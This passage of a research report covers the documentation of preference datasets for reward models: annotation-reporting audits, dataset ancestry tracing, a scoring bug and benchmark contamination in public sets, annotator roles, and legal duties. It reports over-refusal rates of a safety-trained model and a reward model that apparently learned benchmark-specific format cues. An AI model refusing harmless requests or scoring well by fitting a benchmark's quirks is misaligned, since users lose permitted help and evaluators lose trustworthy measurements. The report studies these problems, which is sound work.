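The score is the share of applicable details that a paper reports, so a paper that reports 8 of 16 scores 0.5. Ten details apply to every task, including recruitment, training, pay and the number of annotators. For subjective tasks such as hate speech, the team added five demographic details. The team didn't count agreement between annotators when only one person labeled each item. HH-RLHF and PRISM, with one annotator per prompt, would therefore not lose points for lacking an agreement figure. That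 seems fair, since there is no agreement to report, but it also means a dataset can score well without any evidence that its labels are reliable.

The table shows the share of tasks for which papers reported each detail. The agreement row comes from the audit's task counts, because the audit's published percentages count every agreement measure separately.

| Detail | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
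| How annotators were recruited | 86.9% | 91.7% |
| Whether annotators were paid | 37.5% | 63.3% |
| An exact rate of pay | 18.1% | 31.8% |
| Training of annotators | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Released guidelines | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Language proficiency | 17.6% | 26.2% |
| A measure of agreement | 34.5% | 42.0% |
| Total number of annotators | 49.5% | 68.4% |
| Number of annotators per item | 68.9% | 63.2% |
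| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Most of these figures improved, but not the one for the number of annotators per item, which readers need to interpret any disagreement. Papers also rarely preserve disagreement in the labels themselves. Researchers kept a distribution of votes, instead of choosing one label, in only 14 of the 2,667 tasks.

A few of the audit's other figures are less reliable. Reporting of annotators' education rose from 22.2% to 47.0%, but under the coding rules, education counts as reported whenever a paper calls its annotators experts, and the share of tasks whose annotators were called experts rose from 19.2% to 37.2%. The detailed results also list an agreement value as reported for over 99% of tasks, which can't be right because more than half of them have no named agreement measure.

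The average score rose from 2018 to 2021, rose slightly in 2022 and then rose more slowly. ACL introduced a checklist on data, annotation and ethics in 2022, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement. The checklist may have formalized habits that were already spreading, partly through a similar checklist at the NeurIPS conference in 2021. With only four years of data on either side of its introduction, it's hard to know what would have happened without the checklist.

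Preference datasets may be somewhat better documented than these averages suggest, because they are resources, and papers that create a resource reported considerably more than papers that use people to evaluate a model's output. But the team found its papers by searching titles and abstracts for words like "manual annotation", which favors work by researchers who take annotation seriously. Several of the datasets in open mixtures also come from company technical reports, which the audit doesn't cover. Annotators may also have had training and decent pay even where a paper didn't report it.

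### Tracing a dataset's ancestors

When a mixture is made from other mixtures, the earlier steps need good documentation as well as the last one. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) built a system that works backwards through the documentation of datasets used after pretraining. It mostly covers instruction data, such as mathematics problems with worked solutions, but preference mixtures are nested in the same way.

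The system starts with a dataset on the hosting site Hugging Face and collects its description, code repository, blog posts and papers. Language models read these and list the datasets used to build the original one, with evidence and a confidence level for each. The system then matches informal names to real datasets, discards any source newer than the dataset it was supposedly used to build, and repeats the process for each remaining source. It stops at datasets that have no documented sources or date from before 2020.

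The system started from 83 popular datasets and reached 430 datasets with 971 links between them. Li and colleagues looked for exact duplicates and found that more than 1% of the records were redundant in 17 of the 83. The dataset open-instruct-v1 had the highest share, 46.48%, because the same material had entered it by several routes. Fast-Math-R1-SFT included both a collection of mathematics problems and a larger collection that already contained it.

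In a preference mixture, this kind of overlap gives a source extra weight. If a developer adds UltraFeedback to Preference 700K, which already contains it, UltraFeedback's labels count twice unless the developer removes the duplicates. Exact matching misses reformatted or reworded pairs, so the true overlap can be larger than the measured overlap.

Test questions can spread in the same way. The team found questions from five benchmarks in 19 datasets. Caco-1.3M doesn't list the mathematics benchmark Omni-Math as a source, yet it contains 37.95% of Omni-Math's questions. They came from two of Caco-1.3M's ancestor datasets, which used Omni-Math as a direct source and contained 79.48% and 57.97% of its questions.

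The method can't recover a source that dataset creators didn't write down. People check only the links in which the language models have low confidence, so a high-confidence mistake can get through. The links connect whole datasets, so they can show that HH-RLHF is in a mixture's ancestry but not which of the mixture's pairs came from it.

### A score of 10 for a bad answer

Two well-documented errors in preference data show why it matters to keep records that merging datasets tends to delete. The first is the UltraFeedback scoring error mentioned earlier, which gave some answers a 10 despite very negative critiques. Argilla found it by sorting the chosen answers by overall score, reading from the top, and then displaying GPT-4's critiques alongside them.

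The roughly 2,000 affected examples make up about 3% of UltraFeedback if an example means a prompt, and less than 1% if it means a single answer. The error had already spread to the preference pairs used for the chatbot Zephyr, because they relied on the same overall score. Argilla reported the bug to UltraFeedback's maintainers and Zephyr's developers.

The critiques made the error easy to confirm because readers could compare each one with the score beside it. A merged dataset that contains only a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one has no critiques or scores to compare. A reader might still notice that the chosen answer was bad, but couldn't tell whether a software error or an odd preference was the cause.

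### Benchmark prompts in the Skywork set

The other case concerns RewardBench, the benchmark that Skywork's reward models topped in 2024. Lambert, who helps maintain the benchmark, posted the evidence on GitHub as natolambert, in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*. The script in the post looks for sequences of 7 to 13 words that appear in both a RewardBench prompt and a Skywork prompt. It found matches for 673 RewardBench prompts, 530 of them from the benchmark's mathematics and code subsets.

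A shared run of seven words can be a stock phrase rather than a sign of copying, but some matches are clearly copied prompts. For example, both datasets contain a prompt that begins by proposing a kind of "20 Questions" about the user's personality.

Most of the matching prompts in the training data came from Magpie Ultra. Llama 3.1 405B had written Magpie Ultra's prompts, so nobody expected to find benchmark questions among them. Lambert suspects that Meta had trained Llama on some of these questions and that the model reproduced them. Some RewardBench prompts had come from popular training sets such as Alpaca. If Lambert is right, an ancestry graph of datasets would have missed the connection, because the prompts reached Magpie Ultra through Llama's weights.

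Liu and colleagues removed the matching pairs from the Magpie Ultra part and released the result as version 0.2. They also ran Lambert's script on two other preference datasets:

| Dataset | RewardBench prompts with a match | Matching prompts in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork set, version 0.1 | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork set, version 0.2 | 460 | 445 |
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |

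The correction removed more than 90% of the matching training prompts, but about two thirds of the affected benchmark prompts still have a match in the data. Liu and colleagues think the remaining matches are probably harmless.

After the correction, RewardBench scores rose from 92.5 to 93.1 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the 27-billion-parameter model. A version without any matching prompts performed almost identically. So there is no sign that the overlap had inflated the original scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs reflected preferences that differ from RewardBench's, which is plausible because the overlap was in prompts, not labels. They also used a validation set to decide when to stop the new training runs, which might account for some of the gain.

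Because the dataset has a source field, Lambert's script could check each source separately and locate the problem. The Skywork team then deleted about 5,000 pairs from one part and left the human labels unchanged. Without that field, they would have had to search for the cause by hand. Correcting the dataset doesn't change models already trained on the earlier version, so a model's documentation has to give the dataset's version number as well as its name.

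### Why the labels were collected

Even a complete record of who labeled what may not show what an annotator meant by a label. For example, if an annotator picks a cautious answer about medication over a more direct one, the preference pair is the same whether they were guessing what the company wants, judging which answer is medically correct, or saying how chatbots ought to behave.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a philosophical analysis, distinguishes three roles that annotators can have. They can extend the designers' own judgment to cases that the designers have no time to decide. They can provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community believes. Or they can have authority, which means that their choice gives designers a reason to act because of who the annotators are, as a jury's verdict does. The table splits the evidence role in two because its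 two kinds call for different methods:

| Role | Whom to recruit | A suitable question | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | As noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Is this true, given what you know? | Mostly as noise |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | As part of the finding |
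| Authority | A random or representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | As something to settle fairly |

These roles can justify opposite decisions about the same data. HelpSteer2 excluded pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. This makes sense if the labels are meant to show which answer is correct, because disagreement then suggests an unreliable label. If the labels are meant to show what people like, the disagreement is part of the finding, and excluding those pairs removes it. Agreement between annotators is a good test of labels about facts but a poor test of labels about taste.

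Datasets differ in the role they assign to annotators. The developers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with human feedback, wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They preferred annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Coyne classifies this as extension. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's researchers wanted a "wisdom of the crowd" and mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, which Coyne classifies as evidence. But they also discussed hard cases with annotators in a chat channel, so some of the labels may reflect the researchers' views.

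Coyne considers some combinations incoherent, such as giving annotators independent authority but selecting them for agreeing with the designers. Coyne is writing about single projects, but merging datasets can create an incoherent combination without anyone choosing it. Suppose 60 labels record what annotators thought a company wanted and 40 record what other people liked. If 70% of the combined labels favor one answer, that figure measures neither the company's wishes as annotators understood them nor what the other people liked. A developer who knew the purpose of each label could at least count the two kinds separately.

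Vague instructions can create the same mixture within one dataset. InstructGPT's annotators had to judge whether outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without being told whether to apply the company's standard, the community's or their own. Coyne suggests that such ambiguity may partly explain why annotators often disagree.

A company could also weaken accountability by describing its labels as the public's verdict while choosing, correcting and overruling the annotators. It would then seem to share responsibility for the model's behavior with people who had little control over it. The public would have real authority only if the annotators were representative and the designers had agreed to accept their decisions. LMArena's votes, for example, come from whoever chooses to visit the site, so the voters aren't a representative group.

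AI judgments need a stated purpose too. Coyne's example is Constitutional AI, in which developers write principles and a language model applies them to answers. The principles extend the developers' judgment, but the model's interpretation of a word like "harmful" comes from its training data. The same reasoning would apply to UltraFeedback, where researchers wrote the rubric and GPT-4 interpreted it.

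Coyne's classifications rest mainly on how research teams describe their own work, and a team can state one purpose and pursue another. Even so, recording the purpose takes little effort, and nobody can reconstruct it from the labels later. Coyne recommends separating the dimensions of annotation and choosing a role for each. For example, a developer might ask experts about accuracy and a representative sample about tone.

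### A label that anyone can recompute

For AI judgments, a record could include the reasoning behind each label. An AI judge can explain its verdict, but running it again doesn't show which intermediate decision led there. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, store those decisions separately. Their method labels safety data in four steps:

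1. A language model reads the prompt and records its topic and five yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it has a fictional framing and whether it asks for a specific method.
2. It records four more attributes for each answer, including whether the answer refuses and whether it contains useful information.
3. Eight written rules turn these attributes into one of five verdicts: helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal or harmful compliance.
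4. The answer whose verdict comes earlier in that list becomes the chosen one. If the verdicts are equal or no rule applies, the pair gets no label.

The language model is needed only for the attributes. Anyone with the stored attributes can reapply the rules and get the same label. Lyu and Rahmani also used a logic solver to check that no two rules can assign different verdicts to the same answer.

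Suppose a novelist asks how a character would pick a lock, and one answer refuses while the other explains. The model records that the topic is illegal activity, the framing is fictional, and the request is for a specific method. Under the rules, the refusal is then justified and the explanation is harmful compliance, so the refusal is preferred. If the model misses the request for a method, the same rules make the refusal unjustified and the explanation helpful, so the explanation is preferred. In either case, the label has a complete record and can be recomputed exactly.

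Lyu and Rahmani acknowledge this limit. A recorded derivation shows how a label was produced, and an auditor can look for the wrong attribute in it, but someone still has to check the attributes against the text. The rules can also be wrong. They don't distinguish dangerous instructions from a safe alternative that also contains useful information, so a sensible answer to a risky request can count as harmful compliance.

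The model also failed to produce usable attributes for 8 of 200 human-annotated prompts. All eight were harmful prompts about self-harm, so a dataset built this way could have a gap in an area where labels matter a great deal.

The researchers trained a language model on 465 pairs labeled this way. It refused 40.8% of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, down from 45.2% before training, and 85.0% of toxic prompts, down from 86.1%. These small changes are weak evidence about whether the individual labels are correct.

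UltraFeedback's four aspect ratings are already part of such a record, since a reader can average them again with different weights. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that the binarized version collapses them into a single verdict. Anyone who trains on that version needs to know this as much as they need to know that GPT-4 was the judge.

### Documentation standards and legal duties

Researchers have had templates for this kind of information since 2018. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a list of questions about why a dataset exists, what it contains, how people collected and processed it, what it is suitable for, and who distributes and maintains it. The list also covers who collected the data, how they were paid, and whether the creators kept the raw data. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language data, which describe the demographics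 of both the annotators and the people who wrote the text.

AI judges need additional documentation. Kunilovskaya and colleagues list the exact model and version, the prompts and decision rules, how the system handles context, the sampling settings, and the method for checking the results. The version matters because a label from "GPT-4" can't be reproduced if OpenAI has since changed the model behind that name.

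A datasheet describes a dataset as a whole, which suits a collection with one annotator pool and one set of instructions. A mixed dataset can have an accurate datasheet that doesn't show which source each pair came from. It needs at least a source field for every pair and a datasheet for each source.

The law requires less detail than these templates do. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's July 2025 template for this summary covers broad categories such as public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. The summary is meant to cover training after pretraining too, but it is less clear whether that includes preference pairs used only to train a separate reward model. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act goes further. Its documentation form covers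 the methods and resources used to annotate data, but this information is for regulators who request it, not the public.

California's AB 2013, as passed in 2024, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must state the sources or owners of the datasets, the types of labels, and whether the developer cleaned or modified the data. A developer could probably meet the label requirement by writing that the data contains preferences between pairs of answers. Neither that law nor the EU's public template requires developers to disclose who the labelers were, what instructions they had, or how often they disagreed.

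### Privacy and secrecy

One good reason not to publish everything about annotators is that they could be identified. *Who Annotates in NLP?* reproduces one paper's description of its annotators as a model of thorough reporting. The description gives the ages, genders and ethnicities of 14 annotators, most of them Indonesian, including one from the island of Flores and one from Sumatra. A colleague might well recognize someone from these details. Listing each trait separately offers some protection, but attaching a profile to every label would link a person's traits to each other and to every choice they made.

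Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn against collecting sensitive details where they are unnecessary or unsafe. In preference data, a random identifier for each annotator is enough to learn individual tastes or to find out which comparisons came from the same person. Demographic profiles allow comparisons between groups, but they predict an individual's choices rather poorly. The case for releasing identifiers is therefore stronger than the case for releasing profiles. Identifiers still carry some risk, especially when annotators write their own prompts and mention their health or family.

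Companies have a different reason for withholding data: a carefully built preference dataset is expensive, and competitors could copy it. But without the data, outsiders can't check the results. According to Zhilin Wang's *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025), Skywork-Reward-V2 led seven benchmarks when it appeared in July 2025, but its developers hadn't released the preference data and had no plans to do so at the time.

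Zhilin Wang, who develops competing reward models at Nvidia, suspected that some of the gains came from overlap with the benchmarks and looked for an indirect test. One part of the JudgeBench benchmark has 154 multiple-choice questions that tell the model to repeat its answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK". This instruction has nothing to do with the question, so removing it and the repeated letters should barely change a reward model's accuracy.

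| Skywork reward model (8 billion parameters) | Original accuracy | Without the repeated letters | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2, Llama, 40 million pairs | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 |
| Version 2, Llama | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 |
| Version 2, Qwen | 69.5% | 63.6% | 5.9 |
| Version 1, original data | 58.5% | 53.0% | 5.5 |
| Version 1, corrected data | 59.7% | 53.9% | 5.8 |

The strongest model's training data adds the 14 million discarded pairs with their labels swapped. That model answered 21 fewer questions correctly, while the others answered 7 to 9 fewer, and its lead over the ordinary Llama version disappeared. This suggests that it had learned something specific to the benchmark's format. The result doesn't show how it learned this, and with only 154 questions, the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Zhilin Wang calls the evidence possible but not definitive. Access to the training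 pairs would probably settle the question quickly.

Zhilin Wang also argues that the current rules discourage openness. After the overlap in the Skywork set was discovered, RewardBench added a flag to models known to have trained on that set. Usually, only developers who publish their training data can receive this flag. One remedy would be to mark every model as open-source, open-weight or closed, so that readers can also see when training data is undisclosed. Another is to keep some benchmark questions private, although outsiders then can't inspect the benchmark's labels for them.

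Publishing preference data can also reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. Ai2 describes a project that used the individual chosen and rejected answers in its open Dolci dataset to predict how preference training would change the language model Olmo. The researchers found that training had made the model more likely to comply with requests for one kind of fan fiction, in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. No evaluation had been designed to catch that. The method also detected a change in how the model handled harmful requests.

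A developer who can't release the preference pairs could still publish how many came from each source, who or what labeled them, and what instructions the labelers followed. Liu and colleagues published most of this for their 2024 dataset in a seven-row table.
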